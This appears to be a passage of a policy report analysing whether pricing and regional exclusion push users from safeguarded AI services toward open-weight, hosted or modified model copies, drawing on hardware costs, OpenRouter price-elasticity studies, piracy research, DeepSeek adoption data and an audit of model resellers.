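The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. People often shrink models to 4 bits per weight, slightly less than the 4.25 bits used for gpt-oss. At 4 bits, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, and GLM-5.2 about 370 gigabytes if it has 744 billion weights. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, so it fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, with some room left for the text it is working on.

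K3 would then need eighteen 80-gigabyte chips, and GLM-5.2 would need five. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost $540,000 for K3 and $150,000 for GLM-5.2. The buyer would also have to pay for the rest of the server, electricity and maintenance staff.

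There are cheaper ways to fit a large model into memory. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, mentions small AI computers such as Nvidia's DGX Spark and Apple's Mac Studio, in which the processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory. These can hold bigger models than most gaming cards, but they usually run them more slowly than a data-centre server. They also cost far more than a month of Claude Pro. Thoughtworks compares buying the hardware to building a commercial kitchen instead of ordering food, because the owner pays a lot at the start and then little more than the electricity bill.

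The starting cost is much lower for a small model. In August 2025, Epoch AI priced a top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, at under $2,500. At $2,500, the card costs as much as 125 months of Claude Pro, or more than a year's income for someone who earns $200 a month. Running a copy makes sense for someone who already bought the card to play games, because they pay only for electricity, though it also takes some time.

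The electricity alone can cost as much as a cheap paid service. Suppose a home computer draws 600 watts and generates 50 tokens a second. In an hour it uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours and generates 180,000 tokens. If power costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 9 cents, or 50 cents per million tokens, which is what OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Luna's output. A more efficient computer, a smaller model, or software that answers several requests at once would lower the cost per token. But someone asking one question at a time may save no money by running a local copy.

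### When a rented server pays for itself

A user who can't buy a server could rent one. Suppose that a machine big enough for GLM-5.2 costs $20 an hour. This is an illustrative rent, since rates depend on the chips, the country and the length of the contract. Over a month of 730 hours, it comes to $14,600. GLM-5.2's API costs $4.40 per million output tokens, so the same money would buy

14,600 / 4.40 ≈ 3,318 million tokens.

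The server therefore costs less than the paid service only if the user needs more than about 3.3 billion output tokens a month, or roughly 1,260 every second. That monthly total is 25 times as much text as K3 wrote in the Artificial Analysis evaluation. To reach that volume at GLM-5.2's usual speed, the user would need to be generating about seven answers at once, at all times.

Renting the server only during office hours lowers the bill but not the speed needed to break even, because each hour still costs $20. That speed depends on the rent and the price of the service, and the table gives it in output tokens a second for other combinations of the two.

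| Output price of the service replaced | Server at $10 an hour | Server at $20 an hour | Server at $40 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 per million (Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra) | 69 | 139 | 278 |
| $10 per million (Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol) | 278 | 556 | 1,111 |
| $4.40 per million (GLM-5.2) | 631 | 1,263 | 2,525 |
| $0.50 per million (GPT-6 Luna) | 5,556 | 11,111 | 22,222 |

A rent of $20 an hour for a machine with eight chips may be reasonable. At $30,000 each, the chips cost $240,000, or about $9 for every hour of a three-year life. The owner also has to pay for power, a building and staff, and earns nothing when nobody rents the machine.

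The calculation favors the API in one respect, because it leaves out what customers pay for input. If a company sends three tokens for every one it gets back, GLM-5.2's API costs $8.60 per million output tokens, including the input. The break-even point then falls to about 1.7 billion output tokens a month, although the server must also process 5.1 billion input tokens. A large company that sorts documents all night could reach that volume, but a person who couldn't afford a $20 subscription would not.

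To save a company money, a rented server has to cost less than a hosted open model as well as the paid service. Renting looks much more attractive in the top row, where a company that uses Fable 5.2 heavily needs only 139 tokens a second before a $20 server running GLM-5.2 becomes cheaper. But that company could also switch to GLM-5.2 on someone else's machines and save money from the first request.

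Hosts have a cost advantage because they keep the same chips busy with requests from many customers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 29 providers in late 2025 and found that 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. The Manhattan Institute expects competition to push prices down to the cost of computing, as do Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, whose work MIT Sloan describes. Li and colleagues found weaker price competition than that suggests. For many models, hosts' list prices cluster near the developer's own, while speed and reliability vary more. Choosing the best host for each request did cut the cost of using one Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, by 37.8%, but the team has an interest in this result because it works for a company that offers such routing.

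People who can't afford an API can rarely afford to run a frontier model themselves. They are more likely to use a free tier, a cheap hosted open model or a small model on a computer they already own. Only the last of these gives them their own copy of the weights. If price does lead people to use modified copies, they probably use small ones, so the quality of small models matters.

### How far the copies trail behind

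Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier.

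An earlier Epoch AI estimate from October 2025 put the lag at three months and seven points. That is too close to the May estimate to show that the gap is growing, because a single model's score is uncertain by several points. The May estimate also came before K3 and the closed models of the autumn, so the current lag could be shorter or longer.

The lag depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months at reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly and by six to seven months at hacking. Someone summarizing a contract may not notice a four-month lag, but a programmer fixing difficult bugs may notice it every day.

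Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay from the group that runs a private benchmark called WeirdML, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be seven or eight months. The essay also says that private tests can make open models look worse than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often run these models through outside hosts that promise not to store the data, and faults in a host's setup can lower a model's results. The real lag is probably between the two results, though it will be longer for a user who picks a poor host.

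Models that fit on one gaming card are further behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that they matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, LG's EXAONE 4.0, which has 32 billion weights, scored 74 on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 the previous December, but GPT-5 reached 85 a few weeks after EXAONE came out. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is more than a year old, so the lag may have changed.

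*Self-Hosting LLMs vs API* (2026), a more recent comparison by the server rental company Pulsed Media, named Google's Gemma 4 31B the best open model for a single 24-gigabyte card as of April 2026. On a ranking in which people vote between two anonymous answers, Gemma scored about 20 points below Anthropic's Sonnet and 50 below Opus. Under the usual formula for such rankings, a 50-point lead means that voters prefer the stronger model about 57% of the time. That is a small difference for ordinary questions, but Pulsed Media says the gap is larger on hard tasks. It concludes that APIs are the better choice when quality matters, and that owning the hardware is worth the money for bulk work and private data.

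Someone who runs a copy at home gives up some quality, but the model they get would have been close to the best available not long ago. That may be good enough for people who want help with an essay or a simple program, or for a fraudster who needs a convincing email.

### Reasons other than price

Many people who run models locally have little interest in saving money. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?* (2026), a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, says that discussion of local AI focused for years on privacy, and that typical users had health data or defence contracts. Nearly everyone else used a cloud service. The post argues that a wider group of developers returned to local models in 2026 because of rising bills.

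A local copy keeps sensitive text on the user's own machine. A hospital or law firm might choose it even if a closed service were free, especially when the service stores what users send, as Anthropic did for 30 days with Fable 5. Some hosts also offer more privacy by promising to keep no data, but the customer has to trust that promise.

Control is another reason for a business to run a model in-house. DSHR's Blog (2026) points out that neither the American government nor the head of an AI company can switch off such a model. After the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, losing access this way is a plausible concern. The business can also see and control what it spends.

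These reasons make it harder to tell displacement from ordinary preference. A law firm that downloads a model in the month Anthropic raises a price may have done so to protect client confidentiality, in which case a price cut would not bring it back.

For someone who intends harm, a closed service has drawbacks besides its fee, because the model may refuse and the provider may close the account or report them. Running a copy on their own machine avoids these problems, and removing its refusals adds little to the price. To avoid them, someone planning a profitable fraud would probably accept a weaker model and buy a $2,500 card, whether Claude Pro costs $20 a month or nothing.

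## How users respond to price

If a provider raises the price of a closed model, some customers will use it less. Displacement depends on how many do so and what they use instead. Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where one account gives access to hundreds of open and closed models. Its records show what people bought at which prices, but they are much weaker evidence of how a price change would affect use.

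### Two elasticities and the displacement rate

The own-price elasticity of a service is the percentage change in its use when its price rises by 1%. If a 10% price rise cuts use by 5%, the elasticity is −0.5. Economists call demand inelastic when this elasticity lies between 0 and −1, because use then changes by a smaller percentage than the price. The cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in one product's use when the price of another rises by 1%. It is positive when people treat the two as substitutes.

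Both figures are needed to work out the displacement rate, d. Let a closed service handle Q requests a day and unsafeguarded copies handle C. Let e be the service's own-price elasticity without its minus sign, and x the cross-price elasticity of the copies. A 1% price rise costs the service e% of Q and adds x% of C to the copies, so

d = (x × C) / (e × Q).

Suppose the service handles 1,000 requests and the copies 50, that e is 1 and that x is 0.5 (all invented numbers). A 10% price rise reduces requests to the service by about 100 and adds 2.5 to the copies, so d is 2.5%. For d to reach the earlier example's threshold of one in six, use of the copies would have to grow by a third, which requires an x of about 3.3. As long as few people use unsafeguarded copies, a price rise is therefore unlikely to push d very high. The price rise could still do harm if the few who move are the most dangerous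 users.

Nobody appears to have measured x for unsafeguarded copies. Published figures for e, or for something similar, range from about 0.05 to 1.1.

### Comparing prices across models

The lowest figure comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which found that, across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The study was a joint project of OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has put money into OpenRouter. It drew on records of more than 100 trillion tokens, which include the model, the number of tokens and the billing location, but not the text of any request. The price figure comes from a trendline through a plot of each model's total use against the average price customers paid, over roughly the year to November 2025.

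This slope doesn't show what would happen if one provider changed its price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens, and Qwen 2 7B, a small model, cost about $0.05. Customers paid 38 times as much per token for Claude and used it roughly 9,000 times as much. Claude is a far better model, and its quality explains both the high price and the heavy use. Across the whole market, such differences in quality can hide most of the effect of price.

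Aubakirova and colleagues are careful about causality in places, and say they did not try to analyse it. They also think the average hides differences between customers, and that hobbyists are much more sensitive to price than companies that need a model for important work. If so, an average weighted towards heavy business use would understate how strongly people with little money respond to price.

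### The same model at different prices

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) controlled for model quality by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model. Because the weights are identical, if one host cuts its price and another doesn't, any change in their relative use is probably at least partly due to price. The team collected 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter and estimated the price elasticity in three ways, each time adjusting for differences in speed, delay and the length of text a host accepts.

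| What the comparison holds constant | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| The date | −0.55 |
| The date and the model | −1.08 |
| The model on each date, and each host's usual use for that model | −1.11 |

Comparing each model only with itself doubled the estimate. The preferred estimate is −1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so values from about −0.7 to −1.5 are plausible. Some of the response may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, because the software chooses a host partly on price when the customer doesn't choose one.

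Changing hosts is much easier for a customer than giving up AI or learning to work with a different model, because the customer keeps using the same model. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the whole market's short-run response to price to be much weaker than −1.11. They add that firms may take time to decide whether to use AI and how much, so the response could be larger over several years.

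The estimate covers only open models, because only their prices vary between hosts. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually kept the same price for as long as they were on sale, and that cloud companies reselling them charged the developer's price. Researchers therefore have very few price changes from which to learn how a closed model's customers behave. Anthropic's extra charge for Fable 5, introduced in June 2026, is a possible exception, but the model's shutdown that month would make any change in the use of open models hard to interpret.

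The team also looked at new model releases, which give a rough idea of which models customers treat as substitutes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models hardly changed. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add new use without much reducing use of other models. These comparisons suggest that many customers choose within one company's range before they consider a rival, though other events in the same weeks could have affected the results.

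### Customers who paid more than they had to

Open models were much cheaper than closed ones throughout 2025, but most customers did not switch to them. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combined OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September with scores on public tests. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the revenue. Weighted by use, open models' scores on a test of graduate-level science were about 90% of closed models' scores.

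Nagle and Yue give two figures for the price gap. They write in their abstract that closed models cost six times as much as open ones, which fits their chart putting the average open price at 15.66% of the closed price. Later they give average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a gap of about eight times. They weight both comparisons by use and don't explain the difference, though the averages may cover slightly different weeks. Taboga repeats "around six times" next to the two prices that imply eight. Either gap is large enough to make the customers' behaviour puzzling.

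Nagle and Yue then tested whether price and quality could explain the low use of open models. In a regression on July 2025 data, open models received 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and test scores, depending on which tests the regression included. Some versions of the analysis were too imprecise to rule out equal use, and Nagle and Yue don't claim that openness itself caused the gap. But they point to cases in which customers could have used a better, cheaper model. For example, the open-weight Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two tests at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 got vastly more use.

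Nagle and Yue estimate that customers would have saved about $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025 if they had always switched in such cases. They extrapolated this rough figure from a marketplace with less than 1% of that market, and Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software. The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching. A company may have spent months adapting its software to one model, or may want a supplier it can sue. Some buyers wrongly believe that an open model will expose their data to competitors.

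A modest price rise would probably not send most business customers elsewhere, since they stayed when the alternative cost a sixth as much. But most of these customers were paying for an API. The records don't include people who were already priced out, and the displacement argument is most plausible for them.

### The shift of 2026

OpenRouter's traffic was very different by the summer of 2026. Taboga estimated weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and compared it with total use. The difference is the use of all other models.

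| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | The four laboratories' closed models | Everything else | The four's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four laboratories' share hardly changed in the first year and then fell sharply in six months. "Everything else" includes closed models from smaller companies, so open models did not necessarily reach 77%, but they probably account for most of it. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts open-weight models at 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed in an undated snapshot of OpenRouter.

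The last week in the table began four days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, so people trying the new model out of curiosity may have inflated the figure. Token counts also exaggerate how much work goes to a wordy model such as K3. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a fall from 62% to 23%.

Open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter had moved sharply before. Demirer and colleagues found that it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. But Nagle and Yue, who studied the same marketplace, never found it above about 30% between May and September, and Demirer and colleagues write in their own introduction that it stayed below 30% throughout. The exact levels for 2025 are therefore uncertain.

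### How low elasticity and a large shift fit together

An elasticity describes how use changes when the price changes and everything else stays the same, but much else changed between January and July 2026. If the nearly flat trendline did describe cause and effect, a model that cost 87% less than a rival would get only 11% to 15% more use. Yet use of everything outside the four laboratories' closed models grew almost sixteenfold in those six months. Better models are a more likely reason than price for much of that growth. Nagle and Yue had already found that open models were catching up faster, with the average delay on the graduate science test falling from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

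Better open models can also make customers more sensitive to price. A programmer has little reason to take even a large discount until the cheaper model can do the job. For this reason, Aubakirova and colleagues expected price elasticity to rise as the difference in quality shrank. If they were right, the estimates from 2025 are too low for late 2026.

A falling share doesn't mean that customers left, either. The four laboratories' weekly traffic grew almost fortyfold over the eighteen months and nearly tripled in the last six. Their share fell because they received only about 17% of the tokens added in those six months. Some customers did leave over price. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But a table of totals can't distinguish firms like Lindy from new businesses that never used Claude. The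 new businesses also count as displacement, but only if they would have chosen Claude at a lower price.

### What the records leave out

The usage figures show a shift to open-weight models, but not how many of those models lacked safeguards. A hosted model may run with or without a filter, and both services can appear under the same name. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat each combination of host and model as a separate service, because hosts differ even when the weights are the same. They measured technical differences, such as speed and error handling, so their study can't show which hosts filter requests.

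Modified copies are even harder to find in this evidence. Nagle and Yue leave out fine-tuned models, which would include many copies that had been trained to stop refusing. None of the studies covers models that people run on their own machines. If a price rise led OpenRouter customers to download a modified copy, its records would show, at most, that those customers bought less.

The records don't identify the users either. OpenRouter knows each customer's billing location, but the customer may be an app with users all over the world. The marketplace also attracts people who like to try different models, so its customers probably switch models more readily than most.

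How people used the models is slightly clearer. Aubakirova and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort a sample of about 0.25% of prompts. Roleplay and storytelling, a category that included adult material, made up more than half of the use of open models. Programming and technology made up over 80% of the use of Claude. Open models may be popular for roleplay because they are cheap, or because closed services refuse some of what these users want. If refusals are the main reason, a price cut by closed services would win back few of these users. Either way, most roleplay has little to do with fraud or weapons.

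### What piracy suggests about cheaper access

Music, film and software companies have long competed with copies they don't control, and there is better evidence from these industries than from AI on how the price of lawful products affects the use of such copies. Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel (2015), in *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, used data from 2013 to 2015 to study Spotify, a cheaper alternative to buying tracks that offers a free tier with advertisements and a paid subscription. They found that streaming displaced both piracy and purchases, with about 137 extra streams for every track that people no longer bought. The music industry's total revenue stayed about the same.

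*Media Piracy in Emerging Economies* (2011), a collection edited by Joe Karaganis, attributes piracy in countries such as Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa mainly to high prices, low incomes and cheap copying technology. Relative to local incomes, a CD, a DVD or a copy of Microsoft Office cost five to ten times as much in Brazil, Russia or South Africa as in the United States or Europe. An AI subscription sold at the same dollar price worldwide creates the same problem, and the collection's findings suggest that adjusting prices to local incomes would bring some people into the lawful market.

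The comparison between music piracy and AI copies is imperfect. A pirated song sounds the same as the paid one, but an AI copy is usually a different, weaker model that may need expensive hardware, which should make people less eager to leave a paid service for it. But downloading most open-weight models is legal, so users needn't fear a lawsuit or feel like thieves.

A more serious difference is that Spotify offered the albums people had been pirating, while a safeguarded tier is meant to withhold what some people want from a modified copy. If someone looks for a modified copy because a model refused to write a phishing email, making the safeguarded tier cheaper doesn't help them. The piracy studies are therefore a reasonable guide to people who can't afford a service, but not to people whose requests it refuses.

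### Cheap and free tiers as a remedy

If high prices push some people towards copies without safeguards, providers could try to win them back with cheap or free tiers that keep the safeguards. The same condition that tests a restriction can test this remedy in reverse. Let r be the share of the added use that would otherwise have taken place on unsafeguarded copies, and assume that the rest would not have happened at all. Each added use does harm s on the service and, on average, removes harm r × u from the copies. The cheaper tier therefore lowers harm if

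r > s / u.

With the earlier invented values (s = 10, u = 60), at least one in six of the added uses must come from unsafeguarded copies for cheaper access not to increase harm. If the service's safeguards stop 99% of the harm instead of 90%, s falls to 1 and the minimum falls to one in sixty. A provider with good safeguards can therefore extend cheap access with little risk, even if very few people switch back from unsafeguarded copies. If the safeguards are weak, cheap access may mostly make it easier for new people to start misusing the model.

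No study has measured r, but it is probably small because most people who can't afford a subscription have no use for a modified copy. For the same people, s is probably small too. If so, the main benefit of a cheap tier is that more people can use a decent model, which is a good reason to offer the tier even if it doesn't affect displacement.

Many low-priced tiers already exist. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, total spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1% to 3.5%. The rise would be small partly because open models brought in so little revenue, but also because many of their users had a cheap closed alternative, such as Google's small Gemini models. Closed models such as GPT-6 Luna now cost so little that, for everyday work, another price cut would remove only a small obstacle to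 using them.

Cheap closed models may also be able to regain share from open models. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall in the open share in late 2025 to popular closed models from xAI, such as the fast and inexpensive Grok Code Fast 1. But they found no immediate drop in the use of other models when Grok Code Fast 1 launched. Much of its traffic may have been new, in which case the open share fell without many people giving up open models.

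Providers may have little commercial reason to go further. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a theoretical model in which customers who place a low value on AI take the cheap open model and those who value it highly stay with the premium closed one. The closed provider does best by cutting prices for the customers in between, who might otherwise leave, and letting the low-value customers go. But in practice, a person with little money can look like a low-value customer even if they badly need the service. Reaching them may take a subsidy, or a provider that expects free users to pay later.

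Free access also costs more to provide than free music because each answer uses computing power, which a provider can run out of. Taboga reports that Moonshot AI temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after K3's release because demand exceeded what its servers could handle. Free tiers therefore usually come with limits, and a user who keeps hitting them has a reason to look elsewhere. A higher limit on a small model might keep more of these users than occasional access to the best one. Demirer and colleagues found that most use in 2025 went to models well below the frontier, and that translation and trivia needed the least capable ones.

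A provider could learn much about how users respond to price by offering a lower price or a higher free limit to randomly chosen users in some regions, then asking them and a comparison group what else they use. Surveys would miss people who hide what they do, so the results would be most reliable for students, hobbyists and small businesses. Price is a barrier for these groups, and a provider can lower it. A lower price wouldn't help people in countries the provider doesn't serve, or those who have the money but no payment method it accepts.

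## Exclusion by country, payment method and ownership

Providers also exclude people before they make any request, based on where they live, how they pay or who owns the company they work for. Most of these people want nothing harmful. Where they go instead is a fair test of the argument that exclusion moves people to substitutes, and of the much stronger claim that those substitutes lack safeguards.

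### Country lists, cards and phone numbers

Providers keep lists of the countries they serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in China, Russia and Iran can't reach OpenAI's API directly. OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell the API from unsupported countries. Many developers in China used it anyway for some time, and in June 2024 OpenAI told them that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on July 9. The Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT, so users there have to get around both blocks.

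American sanctions limit what companies may sell to places such as Iran, Cuba and North Korea. In other cases, the provider might accept the customer but can't take the payment. Visa and Mastercard stopped operating in Russia in March 2022, so their cards from Russian banks don't work on foreign websites. Many people in poor countries have no international card at all. A service may also require a phone number that can receive text messages, and reject numbers from countries it doesn't serve.

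A card requirement keeps people without an accepted card out of the paid tiers, but they can still use a free tier if there is one. A country block or a rejected phone number keeps people out of every tier.

### Anthropic's rule on ownership

Anthropic's terms already barred use in certain regions. In September 2025, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (Anthropic, 2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled from those regions through ownership, wherever they operate. That includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. The rule therefore excludes a Chinese group's subsidiary in Paris, but probably not a French company with a small Chinese shareholder. The word "includes" would still let Anthropic refuse a company below the 50% line if it thinks the owner has control.

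Anthropic gives two main reasons. Governments such as China's can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, and a foreign subsidiary can't easily refuse its parent. The companies could also use Claude to advance their own AI models, for instance by training them on its answers.

The company changed the rule because firms from restricted regions had kept using Claude, including through subsidiaries set up in other countries. When the country list excluded them, these firms found other ways to buy access to the closed model instead of switching to an open-weight one.

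The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected. All three train their own models, so they would probably use those instead if they lost Claude. A smaller Chinese-owned company abroad has no model of its own, but it can try another closed provider or use a hosted open model.

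### Where excluded users go

Some excluded people get round the barrier. RTÉ reports that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. These users still get the provider's model with its filters on. Other excluded people give up or turn to one of roughly four substitutes: a hosted open model, a reseller or shared account, stolen credentials, or a model copy on their own machine.

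A hosted open model is the easiest to find. The user opens a website or app, which is often free. Some hosts are in the user's own country and some are abroad.

Resellers buy access from a provider, or claim to, and sell it to people who can't sign up themselves. More informally, several people may share one login that somebody abroad pays for. If the seller is honest, each request still goes through the provider's filters. But hundreds of people may appear to the provider as one customer, so it can't easily tell which of them is misusing the model. If it closes the account, everyone on it loses access, and the seller can open another.

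Stolen logins and API keys are also sold. The victim gets the bill, so stolen access can attract people who can't pay as well as people who can't register. The buyer doesn't get a copy of the weights. This trade is hard to distinguish from reselling, because the resellers that Zhang and colleagues studied did not document where their access came from. A customer who pays in good faith can't rule out that it was stolen.

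Of the four, only local copies and hosted open models can lack safeguards, and many of them still refuse harmful requests. Hardware is no cheaper in an excluded country, and for someone whose only problem is a rejected bank card, a free foreign chatbot is far less trouble than setting up a model at home.

### DeepSeek's share in countries with few American services

The best-known evidence on what excluded populations use comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). It estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers a free chatbot and publishes the weights of its models, has its highest market share in four countries where American services are restricted or hard to get. To show how many people those shares represent, the table combines them with estimates of AI use from *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which set out Microsoft's method.

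| Country | DeepSeek's market share, second half of 2025 | Working-age people who use AI, to June 2025 | Working-age people who use DeepSeek, if the share counts users |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 15.4% | about 14% |
| Belarus | 56% | 7.6% | about 4% |
| Cuba | 49% | 5.7% | about 3% |
| Russia | 43% | 7.6% | about 3% |

Outside China, DeepSeek has a large share of a small market. The last column is approximate because the two estimates cover different periods, but it suggests that more than nine in ten working-age people in Belarus, Cuba and Russia were using no AI service that Microsoft could detect. Although many would not have used one anyway, exclusion may have left more people without any AI service than it moved to DeepSeek.

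The data can't show how much of the other services' loss in Belarus DeepSeek made up, because the answer depends heavily on which similar country is used for comparison. Moldova is slightly poorer than Belarus, and 16.7% of its working-age people used AI. If Belarus would have matched Moldova without any restrictions, and nobody there would have chosen DeepSeek, then other services lost users equal to about 13% of working-age people, and DeepSeek picked up about a third of that loss. Armenia is about as rich as Belarus, but its figure was only 6.2%. With Armenia as the comparison, DeepSeek gained more users than the other services lost.

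The underlying measurements are also weak in these countries. Misra and colleagues count website visits on Windows computers whose owners share usage data with Microsoft, then scale up for people without such computers and for mobile phones. They warn that this data is limited in Russia and Iran, and partly in China. Their list of services includes DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen, but not the popular Chinese chatbots Doubao and Kimi. The 89% for China is therefore almost certainly too high as a share of all chatbots, unless Microsoft later added the missing ones. According to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, Microsoft acknowledged in its report on the second quarter of 2026 that it still didn't count every new service, and expected wider coverage to raise China's figure in particular.

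### Exclusion, price, promotion and language

Even accurate shares wouldn't show that exclusion caused them. Microsoft gives several other reasons for DeepSeek's success. The chatbot is free and needs no credit card, which also matters to people who were never excluded by country. Chinese companies promote it. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds that DeepSeek was common in many places where it was the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, so some of its users may never have tried to sign up for ChatGPT.

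Africa helps separate these causes because American services accept customers in much of the continent. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use there is two to four times as high as in other regions, and Euronews (2026) mentions Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Uganda as countries where it does well. Price and promotion can therefore raise DeepSeek's share substantially without a country block. But none of the African countries is among the four with the highest shares, which fits the idea that exclusion raises the share further.

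South Korea and Israel show the same pattern. Both have well-established alternatives, and hardly anyone there uses DeepSeek, even though it is free. In South Korea, better Korean-language ability probably helped the American services. The best free OpenAI model's score on the country's university entrance exam rose from 16 with GPT-3.5 to 75 with GPT-4o and 100 with GPT-5, and Microsoft counts this improvement among the causes of a surge in AI use. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) also credits better Asian-language ability with part of the growth across Asia in early 2026. A model that handles the local language badly can lose users even in a country where anyone may sign up.

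China shows how heavily displacement depends on having a good substitute. ChatGPT was unavailable there long before DeepSeek released the model that made it famous in January 2025, and it remained unavailable afterwards. In the months after the release, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 8% to 20% in China, while it stayed at about 25% in the United States. Before then, much of the excluded population had apparently used no AI, or at least none that Microsoft counted. A displacement rate measured in 2024 would therefore have been badly out of date a year later.

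Exclusion may also have helped create the substitutes. RTÉ reports that the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. When a provider stays out of a large market, local rivals face less competition, and when those rivals publish their weights, anyone can use their models, including people who were never excluded. Chinese companies had many other reasons to build models, so it is hard to say how much of this growth would have happened anyway. A displacement rate leaves out any growth that exclusion caused, because it counts only the users who leave.

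These figures cover only people who visit websites. DeepSeek's chatbot is an open model hosted by its developer, and Microsoft's method can't detect someone running the weights at home. The data supports Gomes's prediction that restriction moves demand to providers outside Western rules, but it contains no evidence that people moved to copies without safeguards. Microsoft has a commercial interest in how people interpret the data, since it sells the Copilot chatbot and has invested heavily in OpenAI.

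### What resellers sell

Zhang and colleagues carried out the first systematic audit of "shadow APIs", their term for resellers that offer closed models in restricted regions. They started with papers from two leading AI conferences of 2024 and found 92 projects that used language models through an API. The code in 21 of them (23%) sent requests to at least one reseller. They then searched for the resellers' addresses elsewhere and eventually found 17 resellers and 187 research papers that had used them, mostly by authors at institutions in places such as China.

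A reseller's customer knows little about the seller. Individuals who didn't properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the services had shut down by the time the team finished writing.

The team then tested three of the more popular services between September and December 2025. Each sold eight models, making 24 combinations of service and model. To check which model each combination actually used, the team sent a set of chosen questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) failed because the answers resembled a model other than the one advertised.

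| What the customer ordered | Combinations tested | Matched the order | Resembled another closed model | Resembled another open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model from OpenAI or Google | 18 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| An open-weight model from DeepSeek | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Only three of the eleven failures therefore involved a customer who ordered a closed model and seemed to get an open one. In two cases, the customer ordered GPT-5 and got a model that resembled GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model with 9 billion weights. In the third, the customer ordered GPT-4o-mini and got one that resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. If these matches are right, some excluded users move to open-weight models without knowing it, believing they have got round the restriction.

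Some of the matches may be wrong. On a hard mathematics test, the two supposed GPT-5 services scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real one. Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as big as GLM-4-9B, got just 3% of the answers on that test right, so a model of that size is very unlikely to have produced the services' scores. The sellers may have been using a stronger model that wasn't among the reference models. All four matches in the "another closed model" column are to a larger or newer model than the one ordered, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. In a controlled trial with known models, the fingerprinting method was right 96% of the time, but the trial covered only six set-ups.

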